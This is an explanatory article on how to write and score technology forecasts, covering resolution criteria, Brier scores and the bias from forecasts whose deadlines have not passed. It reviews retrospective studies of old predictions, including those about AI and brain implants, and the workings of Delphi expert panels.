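# Forecasting Emerging Technologies: Calibrated Estimates and the Record of Early-2000s Predictions about AI and Brain Implants

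## What a calibrated estimate of a technology date is

Technology forecasting means estimating which machines, materials and processes people will have, how well these will work, and when they will arrive. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines it as covering a technology from its invention to the rate at which it spreads. Modern practice began in the United States with a 1945 survey for the Army Air Forces, followed by the work of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that began advising the Air Force in the late 1940s. Governments and companies now use such forecasts to decide what to fund and what to prepare for.

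People who predict when a technology will arrive seldom say how sure they are. Between about 1999 and 2006, engineers, futurists and expert panels published dates for artificial intelligence that would match people at most tasks, and for brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which let a person control a machine with brain signals. Many of those dates had passed by December 2026.

A calibrated estimate of a technology date is a set of probabilities for when a precisely described event will happen, from a forecaster whose probabilities match how often such predictions come true. About 70% of the events to which that forecaster gives a 70% chance happen. Calibration matters to a hospital or a ministry choosing between paying now and waiting, because it would act differently on a 95% chance than on a 30% chance and needs some reason to believe the number. The National Research Council argues, though,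 that a forecast can succeed without being accurate if it leads to a better decision. That may hold for a single forecast that prompts useful preparation.

### From a bare claim to a forecast

Suppose somebody in 2005 said "brain implants will be common by 2015". Two honest people could later disagree about whether this came true. "Brain implants" might include the stimulators that surgeons were already placing in patients with Parkinson's disease. "Common" has no number attached, and "by 2015" could mean by the first day of that year or the last. The prediction also lacks a probability, as do most old forecasts.

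The first repair is a resolution criterion, the written test that decides whether and when the event has happened. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ask for defined terms, a named source of data, a fallback in case that source disappears, and a ruling in advance on borderline cases. They also recommend checking that a clairvoyant could give the question a definite answer, a test they credit to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. The implant claim fails this test. A version that passes might read: "Before 1 January 2016, at least 100,000 living people will have a surgically placed device that reads their brain signals so that they can control a machine, according to national device registries or, failing those, manufacturers' published totals. Devices that only stimulate the brain do not count." The threshold of 100,000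 is arbitrary, but anyone can object to it before the outcome is known.

A forecasting question with one precise term can still be hard to resolve if its other terms are vague. Rethink Priorities' *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on restaurant sales of cultured meat. The bet capped the menu price at $100, but it still needed an arbiter near the end of 2021 because nobody had defined "regularly sells" or even "restaurant".

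Wording also changes the dates that people give. In 1963 and 1964 RAND ran one of the first large Delphi surveys, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, describe how a panel on automation first considered when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth. The answers spread so widely that the upper quartile, the point beyond which a quarter of the answers lay, was "never". The researchers replaced the item with a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the middle half of the answers then ran from 1985 to 2025. When they added that "comprehends" meant only responding to printed questions, the range shrank to 1984 to 2000. Some of this narrowing may have come from the panel seeing its own earlier answers, and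 Gordon and Helmer found no general pattern of rewording producing agreement. The experts were also agreeing about a different event, since a machine scoring well on an IQ test is a much smaller development than computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth.

With a criterion and a deadline in place, the forecaster can add a probability, say 5% by the end of 2015. That is already a forecast that can be scored, although it leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. Does the other 95% sit in 2016, or in the next century? A full distribution answers this by dividing 100% among all the possible dates, with a share for "never". Here is an invented one, as someone might have written it in 2005 for the 100,000-person criterion:

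| Period | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 1% | 1% |
| 2011–2015 | 4% | 5% |
| 2016–2025 | 15% | 20% |
| 2026–2035 | 30% | 50% |
| 2036 or later | 30% | 80% |
| Never | 20% | 100% |

This forecaster's median date, the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, is 2035. The forecast has no average date, because it gives a one-fifth probability that the event never happens. Without the "never" row, the forecaster would have to move that fifth into the other rows, which would make the median earlier. It would be around 2031 if the forecaster divided the fifth in proportion to the other rows' probabilities.

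The periods in the table come from the questionnaire for the *Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2005), in which Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) asked experts about 858 topics and let them answer "will not be realized" or "do not know". Each respondent chose a single period, so the results show how opinions differed across the panel, but not how unsure each member was. Forty years earlier, Gordon and Helmer had asked their science panel to spread probabilities over several periods. They worked out the year at which each expert's total reached 50% and reported the median of those years. In some later rounds, they also asked each expert for the year by which they were 90% confident the event would happen. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year, so an event with a 50% chance of happening within 20 years would have a 90% chance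 of happening within 36.

Two of the survey's panels considered a direct link between a brain and a computer that would extend a person's intelligence. The science panel's median date was 2020, with quartiles at 1990 and "never"; the automation panel's was 2010, with quartiles at 1985 and 2600. Quoting only "2010" or "2020" leaves out the panels' main finding, that the experts did not agree.

### Four different arrivals

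A new technology arrives in stages. It works in a laboratory, perhaps in an animal, then a first person uses it, then a regulator approves it or a company sells it, and then large numbers of people have it. These stages can be years or decades apart, and a forecast that names only the technology could refer to any of them. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the recent example of "Will Waymo expand to London?", which could refer to a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger in a driverless taxi, all months apart.

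The gaps are much longer for brain implants. Scientists first explored brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) in the 1970s, according to People's Daily's *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use*. China's regulator approved that implant, NEO, for sale in March 2026. Dhawan (2026), in *China’s First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance*, calls this the world's first approval of an invasive motor BCI for routine use outside a trial. NEO is a coin-sized device that rests on the membrane around the brain and lets people with spinal cord injuries move a robotic glove. In 2024, one trial participant used it to grasp a cup and drink. Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant* reported that surgeons had implanted it in 36 trial procedures by the time of its approval. Roughly half a century separates the first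 research from this approval, and use in a few dozen patients is still very far from "common".

News reports can blur the stages too. In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration gave Neuralink permission to run a trial, which Dent (2026) reported under the headline *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*. A careless judge could take "approval" to mean approval for sale and mark a forecast about the American market as correct before the predicted event had happened.

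NISTEP handled this better than most. It asked separately when a technology would first perform the desired function and when people could use it in products or services. It also told respondents to answer for the country where the event would happen first, unless a topic's wording specified otherwise. Under that rule, NEO's approval in China counts, regardless of what has happened in the United States. But "can be used in products" corresponds to approval or sale, and NISTEP did not ask when use would become widespread. That stage is the hardest to assign a date because it has no natural first day. Gordon and Helmer admitted that they had asked for a single date for events that were bound to be gradual. Forecasters usually get around this by setting a numerical threshold. AI software has mostly not needed regulatory approval, so public release takes the place of approval.

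### Scoring the probabilities

Once outcomes are known, a forecaster's record can be judged on both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so among all cases with a forecast of about 80%, the event should occur about 80% of the time (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*). Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can be calibrated without discriminating. For example, if 30% of the technologies on a list arrive by their deadlines, a person who says 30% for every item is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which ones are more likely to arrive. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) restates the usual aim in statistics, which is to make forecasts as sharp, or concentrated,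 as possible while keeping them calibrated.

The Brier score measures both together. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it for rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In the paper's ten-forecast example, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19, against 0.42 for saying 30% every day. Those figures are double what the modern formula gives because Brier added the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so the original scale runs from 0 to 2.

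If a forecaster gives each of ten technologies a 90% chance of arriving by its deadline and six arrive, the squared error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each success and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for each failure. The total is 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.30, and the average is 0.33. Saying 50% every time would have averaged 0.25 regardless of the outcomes, so the forecaster did worse than that despite being on the right side of 50% in six of the ten cases. Saying 60% every time would have averaged 0.24.

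The 0.33 splits into parts. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the first such split in 1973, and the version that Dimitriadis and colleagues use has this form:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score for giving every event the overall frequency. Here that frequency is 60%, so uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It depends only on the events and is largest when half of them happen. Miscalibration is the squared gap between the forecaster's stated probability and the observed frequency, (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. Discrimination is zero because the forecaster gave all ten events the same probability. The total score is miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, or 0.09 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.33.

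A more discerning forecaster gives an 80% chance to five of the technologies, four of which arrive, and a 40% chance to the other five, two of which arrive.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 50% for all ten | 0.01 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% for five, 40% for five | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

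Only the last forecaster beats the uncertainty term, the standard that *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) sets for a useful forecast. This standard is demanding because nobody knew in advance that six of the ten would arrive. Brier made the same point about rain, where in practice the forecaster has to estimate the overall frequency from past records. Even that estimate is hard to make for new technologies, which have few close precedents.

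Squaring the gaps removes any reason to misstate a belief. If a forecaster thinks an event has probability p but announces q, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when q equals p. A score that forecasters optimise, on expectation, by stating their true probability is called a proper scoring rule. Averaging the gaps without squaring them can reward exaggeration, because someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%.

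Counting a forecast as right if it was on the correct side of 50% has a different fault, because 51% and 99% get the same score. Dimitriadis and colleagues class this rule as proper but not strictly proper, meaning that forecasters can't expect to score better by misstating their probabilities, but may score just as well. Calling old technology predictions "right" or "wrong" also discards how confident the forecasters were.

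### What one miss can show

Suppose a forecaster gave an event a 70% chance of happening by the end of 2015, and it did not happen. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses three out of ten such forecasts, so one miss does not show poor calibration, though it is some evidence against the forecaster. If a rival had given the same event 40%, the miss had a probability of 60% under the rival's forecast and 30% under the first forecaster's, so a reader who began by trusting them equally should now favour the rival by two to one. Had the first forecaster said 99%, the ratio would be sixty to one. A bare "will happen by 2015" gives no probability, so a miss can't be weighed this way. One miss would refute the prediction if it meant certainty but would hardly count against it if it meant "more likely than not", and the author can choose the reading afterwards.

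Detecting small differences in skill takes many forecasts. If the true probability is always 70%, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by an average of 0.01 on the Brier score, but chance typically shifts the difference on a single question by about nine times that much. The expected advantage reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 340 independent questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that generated 1,499 questions for evaluating AI forecasters. Gross overconfidence shows up after far fewer forecasts. If ten independent events each truly have a 90% chance, six or fewer will happen only about 1.3% of the time.

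Technology forecasts may not be independent. Forecasts about speech recognition, translation and household robots may all depend on the price of computing, in which case they succeed or fail together, and thirty of them might provide no more evidence than five independent ones. Calibration charts drawn from small samples are also fragile because they can change with the choice of bins. The traditional method sorts forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compares the forecasts in each bin with how often the event happened. Dimitriadis and colleagues did this for 86 rain forecasts in Niamey, the capital of Niger, and got drastically different charts from nine, ten and eleven bins. They propose an algorithm that chooses the bins from the data, on the assumption that higher forecasts should not go with lower frequencies. This removes the arbitrary choice of bins but doesn't make up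 for the small sample.

### Events that have not happened yet

Some technologies in old forecasts still do not exist, so they have no arrival date to compare with the predicted one. Leaving them out when checking the forecasts makes people who predicted early dates look more accurate than they were.

In a hypothetical example, an optimist gave 2015 as the median date for each of ten technologies, and a cautious forecaster gave 2035. By the end of 2026, four have arrived, in 2012, 2015, 2018 and 2023. Judged on those four, the optimist looks accurate, with an average timing error (the year of the event minus the year forecast) of +2 years, while the cautious forecaster appears to have been 18 years too late. But the other six cannot arrive before 2027, at least 12 years after the optimist's date. Across all ten, the optimist's median timing error is therefore at least 12 years, and only two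 technologies had arrived by 2015, when the optimist expected about five. It is too soon to tell whether the cautious forecaster's date was too early, too late or about right.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, isolated the effect by simulating 100,000 random events and an imaginary forecaster who knew the exact probability of each one. The forecaster's probabilities looked too low when they were checked before all the deadlines had passed, using only the outcomes already known, because events that happen early enter the record first. Lehmann then looked for the same distortion in 435,259 real forecasts on 2,018 Metaculus questions. Only 35 of the questions (1.7%) had resolved before a deadline that was still in the future. Including them raised the frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. The distortion would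 probably be larger in a collection of long-range technology forecasts, because far more of the deadlines are still in the future.

Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every forecast whose deadline has not yet passed, even if the predicted event has already happened. This is consistent with keeping unresolved cases, because the deadline alone determines which forecasts enter the sample. If a technology was forecast "by 2015" and still does not exist, the forecast must be counted as a failure. A forecast of "by 2035" is left out until then, even if the technology arrived in 2024.

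A forecast that gives a full distribution can be scored at a cut-off date, before anyone knows when or whether the technology will arrive. The invented forecaster of 2005 gave 20% to widespread brain implants by the end of 2025 and 80% to later or never. Widespread use had not happened by then, so that forecast scores 0.2² = 0.04, while a rival's forecast of 70% scores 0.49. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, 2026) generalizes this to cases where observation stops before the event. The method reduces the forecast to what an observer could have seen by the cut-off, then applies a proper score. In experiments, these scores ranked the true distribution first, whereas some alternatives that use the forecast itself to weight cases could reverse the order.

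Forecasts that give a single date are harder to score fairly. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) finds that medians, other quantiles and ranges can still be scored properly at a fixed cut-off, but average dates cannot. An average depends on how late the latest arrivals will be, which nobody has yet observed.

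## Large collections of old forecasts, scored afterwards

Selected examples can make technology forecasts look either reliable or worthless, so a fairer test is to check the outcome of every usable forecast in a set of old documents. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) did this for predictions Americans made in that period. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. Experts predicted developments in their own fields no better than other people did, and predictions about a technology's effects failed more often than predictions about the technology itself.

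Success rates in later collections range from 12% to 89%. Much of that spread comes from scorers counting different things as successes, but a few findings recur whichever rule they used.

### Computing against other fields

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which lists one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely before the century ended. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges score the list. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) explains that the judges worked independently and rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), with 2 for a good prediction that had materialized and 3 for one that might still happen. A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred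 did.

Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computing and communication passed, compared with below about 50% in every other field. The judges gave some of their best ratings to "pervasive business use of computers" and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and their worst to human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining. Albright attributes the gap between fields to the fact that computing and communication technologies were already getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. The computing forecasts may also have been easier. Muehlhauser points out that nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same hundred items, so it is hard to tell how obvious each one looked at the time.

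In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory found a similar gap in 1990s forecasts about ground warfare in 2020. They took 81 statements from five sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for information technologies (sensing, cyber warfare and command systems) and 0.65 for physical ones (weapons, vehicles and protection). If a score of at least 0.5 counts as a success, 36 of the 38 information forecasts and 30 of the 43 physical ones succeeded. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

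Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues checked roughly 300 forecasts from many kinds of publication in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, though they found nothing in the data to explain why.

### What the scorers counted as a success

Kott and Perconti's 0.76 is hard to reconcile with another result from Fye and colleagues, who found that forecasts looking eleven or more years ahead succeeded only 14% of the time. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, a philosophy article, quotes their conclusion that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses.

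The two groups used different rules. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen near the predicted year, with an error of no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. Kott and Perconti required only that the technology exist by 2020, whether as a fully tested system, a product on sale or equipment in experimental use. If someone in 2000 forecast a weapon for 2020 and an army fielded it in 2008, Kott and Perconti would record a full success, but Fye and colleagues would record a failure because their window would run from 2014 to 2026.

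Some of Kott and Perconti's other choices also affected the score, by amounts that are hard to estimate. They left out vague statements. Where a writer had said that a technology might arrive if research went well, they removed the condition and scored the statement as a definite prediction. They published in 2018, so some of the technologies still had two years to appear. Their list includes both a forecast that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft and one that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons, so the 81 statements could not all have come true. Their highest figure, 89%, is the share of statements that pointed towards an active and advancing area of research, whether or not the technology arrived by the predicted date.

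Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, set a much harsher test. In 2001 and from 2003 to 2005, the editors of MIT's *Technology Review* picked ten technologies a year that they expected soon to have "a profound impact on the economy". Funk took this to mean large sales and looked up the size of each market, mostly for 2015. Only four of the 40 had passed $10 billion: data mining, power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage. Brain-machine interfaces, on the 2001 list, had a market of between $100 million and $1 billion. Seven entries, including "universal translation", were too vague to match to a market.

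Funk concludes that the magazine did far worse than Kahn and Wiener. The comparison is unfair, since a technology can exist and work well without selling $10 billion a year. But Funk did look for technologies that the forecasters failed to mention, which Kott and Perconti admit they left out. Smartphones, cloud computing and six others had passed that level of sales by 2015 but never appeared on the magazine's lists. Funk found these eight in the business press, with hindsight, so they show that the editors missed important technologies but not how often.

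| Study | Forecasts | Counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, from 1967 | Judges agreed that it had materialized by 2000 | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Those 11 or more years ahead | Happened within 30% of the horizon, early or late | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, from the 1990s | Existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Funk | 33 that could be scored, from 2001–2005 | Sales above $10 billion, mostly in 2015 | 12% |

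### Mullins's sixteen documents

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the 30% rule to forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and gave enough detail for others to check its conclusions. Mullins had worked on the study by Fye and colleagues and on a larger sequel in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the sequel verified 1,055 forecasts and again found that numerical trends and short horizons did best. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, then wanted to know whether this held for long-range forecasts and for subjects other than technology.

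Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *The Year 2000*, two NASA studies, *Limits to Growth* and the RAND report by Gordon and Helmer. Mullins's team dropped one document that only cited other people's forecasts and extracted 769 forecasts from the other 16. Eight were unusable, mostly because of vague wording, which left 761. Researchers then looked for evidence of whether and when each event had happened, normally from two independent sources, and a senior analyst checked their work. They reached a verdict on 435 forecasts. They lacked the time or evidence to judge the other 326, which may have been more or less accurate than the 435.

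A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 counted as a success if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Where the forecaster had given a range of years, the team used that range instead. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35%) succeeded. Technology forecasts were close to the average, with 47 of 128 (37%), and economic forecasts did worst, with 17 of 91 (19%).

The team also sorted the forecasts by method. Quantitative trend analysis extends a measured series into the future, while expert sourcing collects experts' opinions, for example through a Delphi survey. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. Its last two columns cover only events that had happened. A negative timing error means the event came earlier than forecast.

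| Method | Succeeded | Average miss, early or late | Average timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 of 80 (48%) | 5.4 years | +0.6 years |
| Qualitative trends | 15 of 37 (41%) | 7.3 years | −0.4 years |
| Models | 41 of 109 (38%) | 5.0 years | −1.4 years |
| Scenarios and games | 40 of 133 (30%) | 6.7 years | −0.8 years |
| Expert sourcing | 10 of 61 (16%) | 10 years | −6.3 years |

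Mullins reports that if forecasts from quantitative trends and from experts were equally accurate, a gap this large would occur by chance about 1 time in 10,000. That calculation treats every forecast as an independent trial.

### Expert opinion, or one report from 1964?

Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts come from Gordon and Helmer's report, whose panels considered automation, scientific breakthroughs and future weapons. If those forecasts were unusually bold, badly worded or about unusually hard subjects, the experts' overall score would be low even if experts generally forecast well. Half of the quantitative trend forecasts come from a United Nations study of urban and rural population, which usually changes slowly.

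Accuracy also varied widely among documents that used the same method. Of the three that used quantitative trends, NASA's *Outlook for Space* got 19 of 28 forecasts right (68%), the United Nations study 17 of 40 (43%) and a Food and Agriculture Organization report 2 of 10. The document a forecast came from seems to predict its accuracy at least as well as the method does.

The NASA studies also affect the technology figure. In total, 34 of their 65 forecasts succeeded. If Mullins classed all of these as technology, only 13 of the 63 technology forecasts in the other documents succeeded, or 21%. NASA also had an advantage over a panel guessing about the whole world, because it could fund and build some of the things it predicted. One prediction from 1975, for example, gave the data rate that NASA's own relay satellites would reach by 2000.

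The wording of the 1964 report caused further problems. It forecast a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" for 1984, but Mullins's team noticed that the bazooka had fitted this description since 1942. They recorded a miss of 42 years, then excluded it from the statistical tests as one of twelve outliers. Five of the twelve events had apparently happened before anyone forecast them, which suggests that the checkers and the forecasters interpreted the descriptions differently. Other entries give a span of years, such as reliable weather forecasts "between 1972 and 1988". These spans appear to cover only the middle half of the panel's answers. If so, an event outside the span would not have greatly surprised the panel.

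Mullins's tables give different success counts for the report. The table of documents lists 11 successes in 61 forecasts but a success rate of 16.4%, which is 10 in 61. One of the 61 forecasts came from a scenario exercise, and if it succeeded, it could account for the eleventh success. An appendix lists only nine expert successes, with a p-value of 0.04, which would mean the experts did significantly worse than guessing. That p-value does not match the counts beside it, because at Mullins's stated guessing rate of 21%, guessing would produce nine or fewer successes in 61 about 15% of the time.

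The main text errs in the opposite direction with its headline finding that every method beats an uninformed guess. The underlying test checked only whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, so passing it does not show that a method is better. Trends, models and scenarios do score above the 21% benchmark for guessing, but experts, at 17% once the outliers are removed, do not.

### The widening window

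Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead to 14% for longer ones. Mullins found no such decline among forecasts of ten years or more, but the 30% rule gives longer forecasts a wider window, from seven calendar years for a ten-year forecast to nineteen for a thirty-year forecast.

Mullins's model of guessing can be used to adjust for this. In the model, an event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, the sum of the longest horizon in the sample (36 years) and the largest error after outliers were removed (23 years). A guess therefore has a 7/59 (12%) chance of success at a ten-year horizon and a 19/59 (32%) chance at a thirty-year horizon.

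| Years ahead | Succeeded | Guessing rate in Mullins's model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 of 47 (34%) | 12% |
| 11–20 | 42 of 128 (33%) | 13–22% |
| More than 20 | 94 of 260 (36%) | 23–38% |

If the horizons are spread evenly within each band, the advantage over guessing shrinks from 22 percentage points at ten years to about 16 in the middle band and 5 beyond twenty, so accuracy probably did decline. Someone planning decades ahead might still reasonably prefer the proportional rule, since a five-year error matters less for a bridge due in thirty years than for one due in ten.

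The same model casts doubt on the 21% guessing rate. Mullins calculated it by averaging over every horizon from one to 36 years, but every forecast in the sample was for at least ten years ahead, and most were for more than twenty. Averaging over the actual horizons raises the rate to about 25%, only about five points below the 30% success rate of scenarios.

### Early and late errors

Across all of Mullins's methods, 236 events had an arrival date that could be compared with the forecast. The forecasts missed by about six years on average. When early and late misses are offset against each other, the events came about one year earlier than forecast on average. Mullins concludes that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, and Fye and colleagues had found the same.

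After Mullins removed the outliers, 423 forecasts remained. That average leaves out 187 of them, presumably in most cases because the events had not occurred by 2018. Including them would make the forecasts as a whole look too early.

The published average error for the 1964 experts' forecasts covers only the 19 events with arrival dates. Those events came 6.3 years earlier than forecast on average, which makes the panel look too cautious. Another 39 events had no recorded arrival. The experts were too cautious about some technologies and far too optimistic about a larger number.

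These figures also contradict the best-known finding from Fye and colleagues, that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. In their sample, expert sourcing produced the most forecasts whose events had occurred. In Mullins's sample, the events had occurred for a third of the expert forecasts and two-thirds of those based on quantitative trends. This does not refute the earlier finding, because one report supplied nearly all of Mullins's experts, but it makes treating that finding as a general rule risky.

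TechCast, a long-running forecasting project, reports smaller errors. Kott and Perconti cite its estimate that forecasts ten years ahead are typically off by three years in one direction and one in the other. Each TechCast forecast gives the year in which 30% of potential users in industrialized countries will have adopted a technology, and TechCast apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when that had happened.

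### Why such studies teach little

Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy, wrote in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that it was difficult to learn from, like the earlier studies. One reason is that some forecasts were vague. The 1964 report predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that only played chess well would count. Even carefully worded forecasts can be hard to score. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but Mullins's team found two sources that disagreed, one of which started at age 15. The team rated 41% of the verified forecasts as needing moderate or heavy interpretation.

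Most of the forecasters also gave no probabilities, so their calibration is unknown. Mullins's team had to interpret their wording. The team counted "will", "should" and "likely" alike as predictions that an event would happen, and discarded forecasts that it "may" happen.

Kahn and Wiener are a partial exception. They wrote that one could responsibly argue for a "great likelihood" of each of their hundred innovations, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. In his 2016 review, Muehlhauser considers whether this means that they expected 90–95 of the hundred to happen. The book's next list supports that reading. It contains 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", or 17% to 83%, so the hundred very likely innovations should have probabilities above 83%. If Kahn and Wiener gave each a 90% chance and 45 came true, their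 Brier score was 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. They warned that the book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future, but even on a milder reading of "great likelihood" they were overconfident.

Muehlhauser's objection about baselines is probably the most damaging. Anyone can build a good record by predicting easy things, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion. A useful baseline would score a simple method on the same events, such as continuing the previous trend or polling educated people at the time. Fye and colleagues and Mullins used random guessing instead, and Muehlhauser does not find their versions convincing. One might doubt them because, for example, the 59-year model assumes that every event will happen within the period and does not distinguish a modest rise in population from a machine with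 a high IQ.

Most of the old forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate, because they had no reason to think that anyone would check. Some groups now check their own forecasts. A committee of the IEEE Computer Society (2024), a professional body, grades technologies each January and meets later in the year to score its predictions. These cover only a year, and the forecasters are also the judges. The personal website jakecuth.pages.dev (2026) sorts old technology predictions into five outcomes, but most entries lack a link to the original statement, so readers cannot easily check the verdicts.

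Muehlhauser also points out that none of the studies assigned methods to forecasters at random, so an apparent difference between methods may really be a difference between authors, subjects or decades. He adds that results from one kind of forecasting may not carry over to another. That is a serious problem for judging predictions made between 1999 and 2006. Only one of Mullins's 435 verified forecasts comes from a document published in 2000 or later, and it failed. Funk's lists are from the 1999–2006 period, but they have no precise dates.

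### What survives the objections

The gap in accuracy between computing forecasts and those in other fields is the best-supported finding. Three groups found it using different samples and scoring rules, so one odd document or lenient rule is unlikely to explain it. It is still an uncertain guide to forecasts about brain implants and AI. An implant contains a computer, but it also requires surgeons, willing patients and a regulator's approval. AI is part of computing, but in 2000 a forecaster could track the falling price of chips much more easily than progress towards human-level AI, which had no comparable measure.

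The scored forecasts also give good reason to distrust high confidence in a single date. Under the 30% rule, technology forecasts of roughly a decade or more succeeded 14% of the time in one sample and 37% in another. These rates differ too much to give a precise starting probability. But a forecaster who is 90% sure that a technology will arrive within the window that rule allows is claiming to be far more accurate than either group, and should have a track record that supports that claim.

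The case for trends over expert opinion is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Fye and colleagues, the 2012 sequel and Mullins all found that quantitative methods did best, but the three studies share staff and much of their procedure. Mullins showed that quantitative trends succeeded more often than scenarios and experts, but could not show that they succeeded more often than models or qualitative trends. A fair comparison would test experts and trend methods on the same questions at the same time, but these collections mostly contain different people answering different questions.

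## Expert panels and the 2005 survey on converging technologies

An expert panel puts the same questions to many people at the same time. If the panel meets, its members tend to follow the majority, give way to a persuasive speaker or defend an opinion because they have already stated it aloud. Researchers at RAND designed the Delphi survey in the 1950s to avoid these pressures. Members answer anonymously over several rounds, so they can change their minds without losing face. Between rounds they see a summary of the group's answers, sometimes with reasons, which may include facts that a member had overlooked. After the last round the organisers usually report the median answer and the quartiles.

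### Four rounds at RAND

For their 1964 study, Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 of them answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. The respondents formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 people returned each one.

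The science panel began by listing inventions that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the replies to 49 items. The second round gave the year by which each member thought each item had a 50% chance of happening. Members roughly agreed on ten items, so in the third round Gordon and Helmer announced the consensus on those and invited objections. They also chose 17 of the remaining 39 for further work, reworded some of them, and asked members with unusually early or late dates to explain themselves. In the fourth round, they passed on those members' reasons and asked for dates again.

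The medians for two of the items moved as follows, with the quartiles in brackets.

| Round | Drugs that change personality, in wide use | Chemical control of some hereditary defects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2050 (1984–2050) | 1993 (1982–2033) |
| 3 | 2000 (1980–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) |
| 4 | 1983 (1980–2000) | 2000 (1990–2010) |

Before the last round, the panel read that a minority expected the drugs to take fifty years or more, because research had barely begun and the public would resist them. The median then moved 17 years earlier. It is hard to know why, because the wording and some of the panel's members had changed between rounds. Gordon and Helmer conjectured that sharper wording had narrowed the range of answers, but they were even less sure what had moved the medians.

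Across all the repeated questions, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width. In Japan, Yokoo and Koshiba's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* similarly found that repeating the questions brought opinions closer together, especially about dates, and that the forecast dates for about a fifth of the topics moved later by two or three years. But a panel can converge just as easily on a wrong date. Gordon and Helmer partly accepted the objection that their method favoured the majority over a far-sighted dissenter. The dissenter could in principle persuade the others with good reasons, but Gordon and Helmer admitted that they had not pressed hard enough for those reasons.

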